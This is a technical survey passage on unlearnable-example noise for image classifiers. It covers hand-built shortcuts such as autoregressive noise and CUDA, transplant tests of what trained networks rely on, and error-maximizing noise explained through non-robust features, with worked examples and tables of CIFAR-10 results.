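This experiment is particularly useful for ruling out damage to the content, because the altered pixels hide almost nothing from a person or a network. Wu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on the clean training images on the same images with the altered pixels, and it classified 99.52% of them correctly. The content was still sufficient to identify the class, yet networks trained on the altered images did not learn to use it well enough to classify clean ones.

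A one-pixel cue is easy to disrupt. Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image, raised clean test accuracy to 61.68%. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, raised it to 71.18%. When Wu and colleagues altered four pixels per image instead of one, accuracy with Cutout fell to 20.15%, as expected if the squares had been covering the single altered pixel.

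### Noise in which each value follows from its neighbours

The three kinds of successful noise described so far put something recognizable in roughly the same place in every image of a class. With autoregressive noise, only the relation between neighbouring values is the same throughout a class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fill in this noise one value at a time, and each new value is a weighted sum of values already there, with weights determined by the class. The starting values are random, so every image gets different noise.

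A one-dimensional example shows how a network could detect this. A series starts with 1 and 3, and each new value is half of the last value plus half of the one before, so it continues 2, 2.5, 2.25. A filter with the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) slides along the series, multiplying three neighbouring values by its weights and adding the results. On the first three values it gives $0.5\times1+0.5\times3-2=0$. It gives zero at every other position too, because the first two weights recompute the value that the last weight subtracts.

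Another class might use 1.5 times the last value minus 0.5 times the one before it. From the same starting values, its series continues 4, 4.5, 4.75, and the filter no longer returns zero.

| Rule for the next value | Series | Output of the filter (0.5, 0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × last + 0.5 × one before | 1, 3, 2, 2.5, 2.25 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 × last − 0.5 × one before | 1, 3, 4, 4.5, 4.75 | −2, −1, −0.5 |

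In both rules the weights add up to 1, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues require of all their rules, partly because it helps the filter work on actual images. The filter's weights then add up to 0, so it returns zero on any region of uniform brightness. Adding 5 to every value in the first series gives 6, 8, 7, 7.5, 7.25, and the filter still returns only zeros. With 5 added to the second series, it still returns −2, −1, −0.5. In a patch of clear sky, the filter therefore responds only to the noise.

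For images, the rule works in a window of 3 by 3 pixels, where eight values determine the ninth, in the bottom right corner. Each class has one set of eight weights for each colour channel, so CIFAR-10 needs 30 sets. The owner fills the first two rows and columns with values from a normal distribution, then moves the window from left to right and top to bottom until the noise is complete. Finally, the owner crops away those rows and columns, along with the next two of each, and scales the noise to an $L_2$ length of 1.

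The search for good weights draws them at random and discards any rule whose values grow out of control. It also runs the filter of each accepted rule over noise from the new rule. If any filter responds too weakly, the two rules are too similar and the search tries again. Finding rules for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor. The same rules then work for any dataset with up to ten classes.

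Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a small convolutional network by hand to show that this noise is simple. The network has ten filters, one for each class. After each filter, it applies ReLU, takes the largest output over all 900 positions and subtracts it from 1 to get the class's score. The matching filter returns zeros everywhere, so its class scores exactly 1. Any filter with a positive output somewhere gives its class a lower score. The network correctly classified all 50,000 pieces of noise in their test.

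The one-dimensional example is too short for this network. On the second series, the first rule's filter gives only negative outputs, which ReLU turns into zeros, so the two classes tie. A picture has 900 positions, so a filter that doesn't match has many more chances to produce a positive output.

#### Why a linear classifier misses it

Linear classifiers classify only about 40% of this noise correctly because of its random starting values. If a series starts from −1 and −3 instead of 1 and 3, the first rule continues it with −2, −2.5, −2.25. Every value has the opposite sign, and the filter still returns zero. The normal distribution produces any set of starting values as often as its negative, so the noise $\delta$ and its negative $-\delta$ are equally common in every class.

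Now suppose that a linear classifier assigns both $\delta$ and $-\delta$ to the right class $k$. With the weights $w$ and constants $b$ used for such classifiers earlier, class $k$ must score higher than any other class $j$ both times:

$$(w_k-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_k-b_j)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -(w_k-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_k-b_j)>0 .$$

Adding the two conditions gives $b_k>b_j$. Only one class can have a larger constant than all the others, so only that class can get both members of such a pair right, and each of the other nine gets at most one. The best possible accuracy on ten equally common classes is then $(1+9\times\tfrac12)/10$, or 55%. This limit applies to noise in general. A classifier could do slightly better on the pieces used to fit it, but the measured scores are all below the limit.

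The same symmetry means that the noise averages out to zero over a class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a trainer can recover a class-wise pattern by averaging the images of a class, but learns nothing about autoregressive noise this way. The convolutional network can still detect the noise because it checks whether the filter's output is zero, and flipping the sign of the noise doesn't change that.

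A ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive noise scored 11.75% on clean test images, compared with 93.62% when trained on clean images. With the two kinds of optimized noise in the same comparison, it scored 16.84% and 26.94%. At half strength, class-wise random noise had no effect, but autoregressive noise still reduced accuracy to 14.28%. A good explanation is that the filter that outputs zero on the full-strength noise also outputs zero when the noise is halved.

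Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also added noise from the same ten rules to photographs of house numbers and to a set of larger photographs, and a ResNet-18 scored 6.77% and 11.65%, respectively. The rules used no information about the images, so the effect cannot come from an optimizer finding and exploiting features of their content. The design assumes a convolutional network, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues were surprised that a vision transformer, which lacks a convolutional network's sliding filters, also dropped, to 19.66%.

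### A different blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), short for "convolution-based unlearnable dataset", creates the cue by filtering the images, whereas autoregressive noise is added to them. The method gives each class its own small random filter and runs it over every image of the class. One weight in the filter, at a random position, is 1. The others are random numbers between 0 and 0.3, so each pixel picks up some of its neighbours' brightness and the image blurs slightly. Dividing by the brightest value brings the result back into the normal range. The owner keeps the random seed secret and deletes the originals.

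With this method, the change to an image depends on what the image shows. It is largest along edges, where neighbouring pixels differ, while a blank wall hardly changes except in brightness. The same operation produces the noise for every image in a class, but the noise itself has no common pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues judged from a t-SNE plot that the noise is not linearly separable, though such plots are weak evidence.

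They also worked out a simplified case that gives a better reason to expect a nonlinear cue. Take two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, whose points are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same spread in all directions. The best classifier for these clean data has a flat boundary. Now blur each class with its own filter, which amounts to multiplying its points by a matrix $A_y$. The points of class $y$ then have mean $yA_y\mu$ and covariance $A_y^2$. The best classifier compares how likely a point is under each class, and this comparison contains the term

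$$x^\top\left(A_{-1}^{-2}-A_{1}^{-2}\right)x ,$$

which vanishes only when the two blurs are the same. If they differ, the boundary is curved, because the way in which the values of a point vary together now gives away its class. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, there are always filters for which this classifier does worse on clean data than the original flat one. The classifier in the proof is the best possible one for the blurred data. It has no preference for easy cues, and it uses the blur simply because the blur is informative.

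A ResNet-18 trained on blurred CIFAR-10 images reached 18.48% accuracy, compared with 94.66% for clean data. The blurring took 10.8 seconds. This is an imperfect test of whether an easy cue is enough, because blurring also removes detail, which could lower accuracy even without a cue. A control that used one filter for all classes would show how much of the drop comes from the lost detail.

The other weakness is the size of the change. This filtering method hardly lowered accuracy once Liu and colleagues clipped the change to 8/255. Clipping makes the change smaller but also distorts it, because an image is no longer exactly filtered once its largest changes are cut off. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoided this with their own noise by scaling down each whole pattern until its largest value was 8/255, since cutting off single values would have broken the rule that links neighbours. With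 the scaled noise, accuracy was still only 20.49%.

In training without the usual random crops and flips, the clipped blur still reduced accuracy from 83.93% to 65.47%. Some of the cue evidently survives the clipping, but the crops and flips make most of what remains useless to the network.

### Noise from a linear classifier

Perturbation-Induced Linearization, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, falls between the hand-built and optimized methods. The owner optimizes the noise for each image, but uses a linear classifier as the surrogate. Liu and colleagues chose the name because they think the method makes the trained network behave more like a linear model.

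The owner first trains the linear classifier $f$ on the clean images for 30 rounds and freezes it. The owner then adjusts the noise of each image in 30 steps, within the limit of 8/255, to lower a loss with two parts:

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,u\big).$$

The $L_{\text{CE}}$ term is low when the classifier, given only the noise, predicts the image's class. The $L_{\text{KL}}$ term is low when the classifier, given the image minus the noise, predicts the uniform distribution $u$, in which all classes are equally likely. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on making the noise easy to classify. The owner publishes $x-\delta$, subtracting the noise, whereas the other methods add it.

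This classifier has no constant terms, so its scores for $x-\delta$ are its scores for $x$ minus its scores for $\delta$. Suppose it gives a picture of a ship 2 points for "ship" and 0 for everything else. Noise with the same scores satisfies both parts of the loss. The classifier labels the noise a ship, and subtracting the noise from the picture leaves 0 points for every class, so the classifier can no longer classify the picture. A network trained on the published images can still predict the label from the noise if it learns to associate the *negative* of the ship noise with ships.

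Since the $L_{\text{CE}}$ part has nine times the weight, the noise may well shift the ship score by more than 2 points. The surrogate would then give the published picture a lower ship score than a blank image. In that respect, the method resembles error-maximizing noise made with a very simple surrogate.

A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 12.77% on the clean test set, down from 92.11%, and four other networks scored between 14.05% and 20.32%. On their equipment, Liu and colleagues made the noise in 40.53 seconds, while error-minimizing noise took 1,650 seconds. Making effective noise within the usual limit evidently doesn't require a deep surrogate.

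It is less clear here that the noise works only because it is easy to learn, since the $L_{\text{KL}}$ part deliberately suppresses content. Liu and colleagues also made noise with an untrained linear classifier. Its weights are random and it cannot recognize anything in a picture, so its noise can provide a cue but has no useful information about which content to suppress. When the trainer also rotated images at random, this noise left accuracy at 27.99%, compared with 18.15% for the full method. The cue accounts for most of the drop, and information about the content adds to it.

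### What makes a cue easy enough

The accuracies in the original papers are not quite comparable because the teams trained their networks differently. Liu and colleagues reran most of the methods with the same training procedure, under which a ResNet-18 trained on clean images scores 91.45%. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The times also come from Liu and colleagues, except those for the one-pixel method and unclipped CUDA, which come from the original papers.

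| Noise | Limit on the change | Original result | Rerun by Liu and colleagues | Seconds to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube patches | Overall strength | 13.54 | 23.92 | 2.5 |
| One pixel | One pixel, any amount | 15.56 | – | about 30 |
| Autoregressive | Overall strength | 11.75 | 17.57 | 15,230 |
| CUDA | None | 18.48 | 24.74 | 10.8 |
| CUDA, clipped | 8/255 per value | – | 87.45 | 9.11 |
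| Perturbation-Induced Linearization | 8/255 per value | 12.77 | 12.87 | 40.53 |
| Error-minimizing, for comparison | 8/255 per value | 19.93 | 24.82 | 1,650 |

The hypercube noise did worse in the rerun, perhaps because Liu and colleagues limited its $L_2$ length to 1, while Yu and colleagues had used about 1.3. It was still slightly more effective than error-minimizing noise. Autoregressive noise took the longest by far, so noise that needs no surrogate isn't always quick to make.

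The hand-built shortcuts that work look very different from each other, but each keeps something constant across the images of a class, whether a pattern, a pixel, a relation between neighbouring pixels or a blur. Random sample-wise noise has no such constant feature, and it does no harm to the trained model. The cue must also differ between classes so that a model can use it to predict the label, which is why the search for autoregressive rules rejects any that are too similar.

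The shortcut must also survive the trainer's random changes to the images, which the hypercube noise without patches and the clipped blur did not. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 187 papers on keeping information out of models and describe methods for making data unlearnable as often fragile under ordinary training algorithms and image augmentation.

Finally, the network must be able to detect the cue easily, and which cues are easy to detect depends on the network. The convolutional filters in most image classifiers are very well suited to detecting autoregressive noise, but a linear classifier can barely use it. Class-wise random noise is trivial for a linear classifier to learn, whereas a VGG-19 mostly did not use it.

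Being easy to learn may not be enough to make noise an effective shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reasoned that noise should be easy to learn if a simple convolutional network can classify it perfectly, and their prediction held for autoregressive noise. But a simple classifier can also sort class-wise random noise perfectly, and that noise often fails. Even when a simple solution exists, a given network may not find it early enough to matter. Calling noise easy only for the networks that end up relying on it would make the explanation circular, so researchers need a measure of ease that doesn't depend on the final test accuracy, such as how quickly the network learns the noise.

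### From hand-built noise to optimized noise

Subject to those conditions, the hand-built shortcuts show that an easy cue can keep a network from classifying clean images, even when the cue is nearly invisible and the content is intact. They don't show that error-minimizing or error-maximizing noise works in the same way. Yu and colleagues draw that further conclusion when they write that their experiments confirm that advanced attacks succeed by providing shortcuts. The evidence is that the optimized noise is also easy to classify and has a similar effect, which makes a shared cause likely but doesn't rule out others. For example, error-maximizing noise seems to contain features of the wrong class, and those features, as well as the ease of the cue, might mislead a network.

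Kinds of noise that lead to similar accuracies can also rely on different cues. When Liu and colleagues turned the training images grey, error-minimizing noise stopped working altogether (89.15% clean test accuracy) and the hypercube noise nearly stopped working (82.79%), so both must depend heavily on colour. Error-maximizing noise was unaffected (19.38%). This suggests that the hand-built noise models error-minimizing noise reasonably well and error-maximizing noise less well. Neither comparison shows what a network has learned from the optimized kinds of noise, so researchers have to test the trained networks directly.

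## Tests of what trained models respond to

Since the noise is available as a separate file, researchers can add noise made for one class to a picture of another and test whether a trained network relies on the noise or the content. Given a picture of a frog with noise made for a ship, the network will answer "frog" if it relies on the content and "ship" if it relies on the noise.

### Moving the noise to another picture

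Wu and colleagues ran this transplant test on whole training sets. They shuffled the noise among the pictures and gave each new combination the label of its noise:

$$\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\}\ \longrightarrow\ \{(x_j+\delta_i,\,y_i)\},$$

where $x_j$ is another picture from the set. A network that relied only on the noise would score 100% on the shuffled set. A network that relied only on the content would score about 10%, because one picture in ten happens to belong to the same class as its new noise.

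The table gives their results for three ResNet-18 networks, in percent.

| Tested on | Trained on clean images | Trained on error-minimizing noise | Trained on the one-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.96 | 25.16 | 15.48 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 94.00 | 99.99 | 15.54 |
| Error-minimizing noise, shuffled | 9.97 | 48.97 | 10.15 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.52 | 25.07 | 99.97 |
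| One-pixel shortcut, shuffled | 9.82 | 10.35 | 72.43 |

The network trained on clean images ignored the transplanted noise and gave the answer that matched it about 10% of the time. The network trained on error-minimizing noise did so 48.97% of the time, and the one trained on the one-pixel shortcut 72.43% of the time. Pictures that happened to match their new noise can account for at most 10 points of these scores, so when the picture and noise didn't match, the latter two networks followed the noise in at least 43% and 69% of cases, respectively. The scores don't distinguish between other answers that matched the picture and those that matched neither.

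Each network responded only to the noise it was trained on. The network trained on error-minimizing noise scored 10.35% on shuffled one-pixel images, and the network trained on one-pixel images scored 10.15% on shuffled images with error-minimizing noise. Training had evidently made each network sensitive to a particular cue rather than to small changes in general.

The score for the one-pixel shortcut may be too low. Wu and colleagues define the noise as the difference between the new colour and the old one. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and the method turns it black, the noise is −0.6. Adding this noise to a picture where the same pixel has a brightness of 1 gives 0.4, which is grey. If they added this difference to other pictures, as their formula implies, many pixels did not have the colour that the network had learned.

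Liu and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with more kinds of noise. They also added noise from the training set to clean test pictures that the network had never seen. With their own noise from a linear classifier, the network's predictions matched the noise for 96.60% of training pictures and 96.36% of test pictures. The figures were both 99.52% for autoregressive noise, 88.96% and 88.49% for NTGA noise, and about 94% for the hypercube patches. The training and test figures are almost the same, so these networks had not simply memorized which noise went with which picture.

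These results are also evidence against the early view of Huang and colleagues that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label. Autoregressive noise and the noise from a linear classifier differ from image to image, but when either was added to a new picture, networks still recognized the noise's class nearly every time. The networks must have learned something that all the noise for a class has in common.

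### What a low score means

Liu and colleagues got a very different result with robust error-minimizing noise, which the owner computes with a surrogate trained on adversarial examples. The network's answer matched this noise for only 17.71% of training pictures and 17.97% of test pictures, not far above the 10% expected from a network that ignores the noise.

However, the same network classified only 20.02% of the training pictures correctly without any noise. It seems to need the noise, which it would not if it recognized these pictures by their content. Yet the noise loses most of its effect when added to another picture.

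One possible reason is that the noise works only with the image it was made for, such as by strengthening a texture already there. With CUDA's class-wise blur, for example, subtracting a photograph of a ship from its blurred copy leaves mostly a faint outline of the ship. Adding that outline to a picture of a frog doesn't blur the frog. A network could therefore detect the blur perfectly and still fail a transplant test that added only this difference to another image.

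Alternatively, the new picture may mask the cue. Linear classifiers correctly classified 93% to 100% of robust noise on its own but only about 80% of the images that contained it, so the noise does contain a cue, but the image content makes it harder to detect. Testing the network with the noise on a plain grey background would help to decide between the two explanations. If the network classified the noise correctly there, the new picture must have been interfering.

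A high transplant score is therefore good evidence that a network relies on the noise, but a low score is ambiguous. The 48.97% for ordinary error-minimizing noise is ambiguous too, since some of that noise may also depend on the image it was made for. Even a high score doesn't show that the noise is a meaningless pattern, since error-maximizing noise seems to contain features of a wrong class.

### Matched, mismatched and random noise

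Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, predicted that a network that uses only the noise would score 100% on test pictures when the noise matches the picture's class, 0% when it belongs to another class, and 10% when its class is random. They tested networks trained on four kinds of protected CIFAR-10 images, including Regions-4, which uses a grid-like pattern for each class. All four methods tie the cue to a class instead of a single image, so it can be produced for new pictures.

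| Noise on the test picture | Predicted | CUDA | One pixel | Autoregressive | Regions-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the picture's own class | 100 | 93.17 | 86.33 | 100 | 99.99 |
| From the next class | 0 | 6.38 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.25 |
| From a random class | 10 | 14.88 | 12.41 | 10.40 | 10.42 |

A network that has learned a shortcut should score well on new images that contain the same cue, and the scores for matching noise fit this. But the noise and content agree in these pictures, so a high score could come from either. The mismatched pictures distinguish between these explanations. With autoregressive noise from the wrong class, the network classified no test pictures correctly. With CUDA, accuracy was 6.38% when the blur came from the wrong class, compared with 23.25% on clean test pictures, so the blur overrode most of the network's limited ability to use the content.

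The third row, the random condition, adds little to the first two. One picture in ten receives matching noise and the rest receive mismatched noise, so the result is close to a weighted average of theirs. For CUDA, that average is $0.1\times93.17+0.9\times6.38$, or 15.06%, and the measured figure was 14.88%.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura conclude that the networks learn a pattern for each class "as opposed to any useful features from data". The results support the part about the pattern, but they don't rule out useful features, because a test with conflicting cues shows only which cue is stronger. For example, if the noise added 10 points to the score of its class and the content added 3 points to the score of the right class, accuracy would be 0% when the two conflict and 100% without noise.

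Low accuracy on clean images rules out this extreme case. Together, the tests show that the networks' answers depend on the noise and that the networks use the content poorly when the noise is absent. The tests record only the final answer, so they don't show what the inner layers compute. The final answers also draw on content sometimes. In the same paper, a network trained on CUDA's version of CIFAR-100 classified 17.33% of clean test images correctly, compared with 1% by chance.

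### Training sets that are only partly protected

A network can still learn from the content of images that are left unprotected. When Yu and colleagues protected a single class of CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 2.4% of that class's clean test images and 94.6% of those from the other nine classes. Hypercube patches gave almost the same results. When they protected three or five classes with either kind of noise, accuracy stayed between 0.6% and 3.1% on those classes and above 93% on the others.

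These scores for protected classes are well below chance, probably because the absence of noise is a cue that an image belongs to another class. That cue disappears when every class is protected, and accuracy was higher in that case, at 19.93% for error-minimizing noise and 13.54% for the patches. Accuracy of 2% or 3% is therefore strong evidence that the network relies on the noise, but it understates how much the network has learned about the class. A network could recognize some features of a frog and still predict another class because the noise is missing.

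Liu and colleagues looked at the probabilities a network assigned to each class. When they protected only the bird class, the network was confident and mostly right about the other nine, but its answers for clean pictures of birds were uncertain and almost random. When they protected all ten classes, it was uncertain about nearly everything, and most of its wrong answers were from a few classes, such as car, bird and truck.

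In practice, a trainer is more likely to have a mixture of clean and protected images from every class. Yu and colleagues compared training on such a mixture with training on only its clean images. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that each model classified correctly.

| Share of images protected | Clean part alone | With error-minimizing noise | With error-maximizing noise | With hypercube patches |
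|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| 80% | 86.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

Yu and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that the network learned little from the protected images. The results with 50% and 20% of the images protected are weak evidence for this, because even clean images would have added little. A network trained on the full clean set scored 94.69%, only 2.3 points above the 92.4% from half the set.

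The comparison with 90% of the images protected is much more informative. Clean versions of the other 45,000 images would have raised accuracy by about 12 points, from 82.6% to 94.69%. With hypercube patches added, those images raised it by 3.1 points, about a quarter as much. In the table, going from 5,000 clean images to 10,000 raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so a gain of 3.1 points corresponds to roughly 4,000 clean images at most. Liu and colleagues similarly estimated that 45,000 images protected with their own noise helped less than 5,000 additional clean ones.

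It is hard to say how much of the gain is real. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 90% protected and 10% clean images, using eight kinds of noise, and compared them with models trained on the clean images alone. The mixture gave higher accuracy every time, by 1 point for error-minimizing noise and by 9.3 points for error-maximizing noise. But the accuracy from clean images alone varied from 68.78% to 77.96% in their tables, a range about as large as the biggest gain. Those runs used no protected images, so the variation must come from the choice of clean images or from chance in training. All eight differences were positive, which suggests that protected images help a little, though some of the comparisons shared a baseline.

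A larger training set can also help because the network makes more updates in each pass through it. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues controlled for this by resampling the clean images until the set had its original size. Training on the clean images alone then gave similar accuracy to training on the mixture of clean and protected images at most proportions, and both accuracies fell sharply only when more than 80% of the images were protected. With 40% of the images clean, training on the clean images alone gave 88.56% accuracy.

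If the extra points are real, the network probably learned some content from the protected images. The gain is a poor measure of how much, because accuracy rises only when the network learns something from the protected images that it doesn't learn from the clean ones. A network might learn the shape of a ship from both and be no more accurate than if it had learned it from the clean images alone. It could also learn the shape from the clean images and then use it to recognize protected ones.

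### Why protected images barely affect learning from clean ones

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why protected images neither help nor hinder learning from clean ones. Let $\alpha$ be the share of protected images, $L_u$ the average loss on them and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean images. The trainer lowers the combined loss $\alpha L_u+(1-\alpha)L_c$ by moving the weights a small step of size $\eta$ against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To a good approximation, the step changes the clean loss by

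$$\Delta L_c=-\eta\left[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\right].$$

The last term is the progress due to the clean images. The term before it is the effect of the protected images, which help if it is positive and interfere if it is negative. Liu and colleagues assume that the two gradients are perpendicular throughout training. Their product is then zero, which leaves

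$$\Delta L_c=-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2 .$$

The clean loss therefore falls as if the network were training on the clean images alone, with the step size multiplied by $1-\alpha$. If 90% of the images are protected, each step makes a tenth as much progress. For example, if a network has only two weights, and the clean loss depends only on the first and the protected loss only on the second, training can lower each loss without affecting the other.

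The result covers a single small step and the loss on clean training images. It extends to a whole training run only if the assumption holds at every step, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee high test accuracy.

Liu and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the gradient for a batch of protected images with the gradient for the same images without noise. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the first epoch, the cosine was at least 0.99 for five of the eight kinds of noise, and for autoregressive noise it was still 0.97 in the fourth epoch. By the tenth epoch, it was between −0.10 and 0.01 for all eight. The assumption therefore fails early in training, when learning from many protected images also reduces the loss on clean ones. This could explain some of the extra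 points in the mixed sets.

The check also used networks trained only on protected images, whereas the theorem is about mixtures. In a mixture, the clean images continue to train the network on content, so the angles might be different. The protected images could also have little effect even if the gradients were not perpendicular. Once the network fits them well, their loss is close to zero and their gradient is very small, so its dot product with the clean gradient is small at any angle. This is close to Huang and colleagues' original idea that there is "nothing to learn" from such images.

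Noise of another kind can interfere with learning from clean images. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, aimed to raise the Bayes error, which is the error that even the best possible classifier would make:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\max_c p(y=c\mid x)\right].$$

If 70% of the images with a certain appearance are cats and 30% are dogs, the best classifier labels them all "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the labels of similar images in the dataset, giving more weight to closer ones. They then change each image, within a limit, in the direction that raises the estimated error. In their two-dimensional example, this generally moves points towards the other class.

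A network trained on half of CIFAR-10, all of it clean, reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with noise from an existing method raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it with noise from a new method reduced accuracy to 69.68%. The new noise makes the classes harder to tell apart and isn't designed to provide a cue for the right one. The network probably cannot fit these images with a shortcut, so it has to reconcile them with the clean images. If so, adding noisy images doesn't disrupt how the network learns content only when an easy cue lets it fit those images separately.

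## Noise that carries features of the wrong class

Error-maximizing noise is hard to explain as a shortcut alone, because networks trained on images with this noise can be systematically wrong about clean images. The main rival explanation is that the noise added to a picture of a cat contains features that distinguish another class, such as dogs, and the network learns to label those features "cat".

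The untargeted version of this noise solves the first problem below and the targeted version the second, where $f$ is the trained surrogate, $y$ the true label and $y'$ a chosen wrong one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y').$$

Fowl and colleagues adjusted the noise in 250 steps and kept the true labels. A network trained on these images classified only 6.25% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It also misclassified the clean versions of its own training images, so its low test accuracy was not due to the test images being unfamiliar.

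### Accuracy below chance

A network whose answers have nothing to do with what the pictures show should score 10% on ten equally common classes, even if it answers "truck" every time. If the answer $\hat{y}$ is independent of the true class $y$, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}P(y=k)\,P(\hat{y}=k)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}P(\hat{y}=k)=\frac{1}{10}.$$

Random guessing on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would give an accuracy of 10% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so 6.25% is far too low to be chance. The network must have learned class-related features of real images and associated them with the wrong labels.

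A score of 6.25% doesn't show how much a network learned. A network would get that score if it recognized 37.5% of the pictures but always gave them a wrong label, and guessed among the ten classes on the rest. The pattern of mistakes is more informative, and Fowl and colleagues found that the trained networks confused the same classes as the surrogate model.

When only one class is protected, the absence of noise probably explains the very low scores. It can't be the reason here, since every class carried noise in training.

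Ye, Su and Qian (2025) measured a higher accuracy, 29.85%, in *How Far Are We From True Unlearnability?*. That result doesn't rule out systematic mistakes, but it isn't evidence of them by itself.

### Useful features that people cannot see

The idea that adversarial noise contains real features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change to each image:

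$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

An invented example shows how a feature can be predictive, fragile and invisible at once. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a dog picture is shifted by 0.01 in a direction set by a fixed pattern, and that cat pictures have the opposite shifts. The values also vary at random by about 0.2, which hides the shifts from a person. A classifier can flip the signs to match the pattern and add everything up. The shifts then total 30.7 for dogs and −30.7 for cats, while the random variation grows only to about 11, so the sign of the total is right 99.7% of the time. But noise of 8/255 per value can move the total by 96, enough to turn an average cat's −30.7 into 65.7. In the notation above, the correlation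 is 0.94 on clean images and about −2 after the worst change. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the exact figures are only illustrative.)

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They chose a wrong target class for each training image, added noise until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and changed the label to match. Every image in the new set looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

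When they chose the targets at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. The noise was the only thing in the training images that predicted the new labels, so it must have contained something that also helps classify real photographs.

With random targets, only the noise predicts the label, so the networks might learn from faint traces of ordinary visible features if the noise adds any. Ilyas and colleagues largely ruled out this explanation with a second version, in which the original class determined the target. For example, all dog images might be labeled "frog". The visible content then also predicts the new label, but a network that relied on it would classify clean dog images as frogs and score close to zero. The networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and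 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses to this work. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that the definition excludes almost nothing, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile one that takes the same values on all natural images and differs only on altered ones. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that the definition allows such features but argued that they cannot explain the experimental results. Noise would flip only the useless part of such a feature, so a network trained on the altered images would not do well on clean ones. The experiments support the original claim more strongly than the definition does.

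### Cats with dog-like noise

Suppose an owner adds dog-like noise to every cat picture and cat-like noise to every dog picture, but keeps the true labels. In the invented example, the cat pictures now have an average total of 65.7 and the dog pictures −65.7. A network trained on these pictures learns that a positive total means "cat". A clean dog picture has a total of about 30.7, so the network classifies it as a cat.

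The shape of the animal still predicts the right label in training, and the network may learn that as well. On a clean dog, the shape then counts towards "dog" and the faint feature towards "cat", and the prediction depends on which the network weights more heavily. Unlike hypercube patches, which are absent from clean pictures, this noise imitates a feature that clean pictures do have, but there the feature indicates the other class.

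Nakkiran derived this kind of data protection from the relabelling experiment in 2019, two years before Fowl and colleagues published their method. Let $X'$ be an image of class $Y$ with noise that makes the surrogate classify it as $Y+1$, where the classes are numbered and the first follows the last. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that a network trained on $(X',\,Y+1)$ often assigns a clean image $X$ to its true class $Y$. Subtracting 1 from every training label only renames the classes, so a network trained on $(X',\,Y)$, with correct labels, must assign clean images to class $Y-1$ just as often. Using the original figures, it would misclassify 43.7% of clean images this way, for example cats as birds and dogs as deer.

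Nakkiran made adversarial noise that was meant to contain no features of the wrong class. At each step, the noise moved the image towards the target class for one network while keeping ten others, trained from different random starts, on the true class. This noise fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial noise fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

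Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of noise. The table gives the results after the same renaming, as percentages of clean test images. The networks were trained with correct labels and noise of up to 8/255.

| Noise in training | Assigned to the true class | Assigned to the class before it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial noise | 40.4 | 23.7 |
| Noise that fools only one network | 75.9 | 2.5 |

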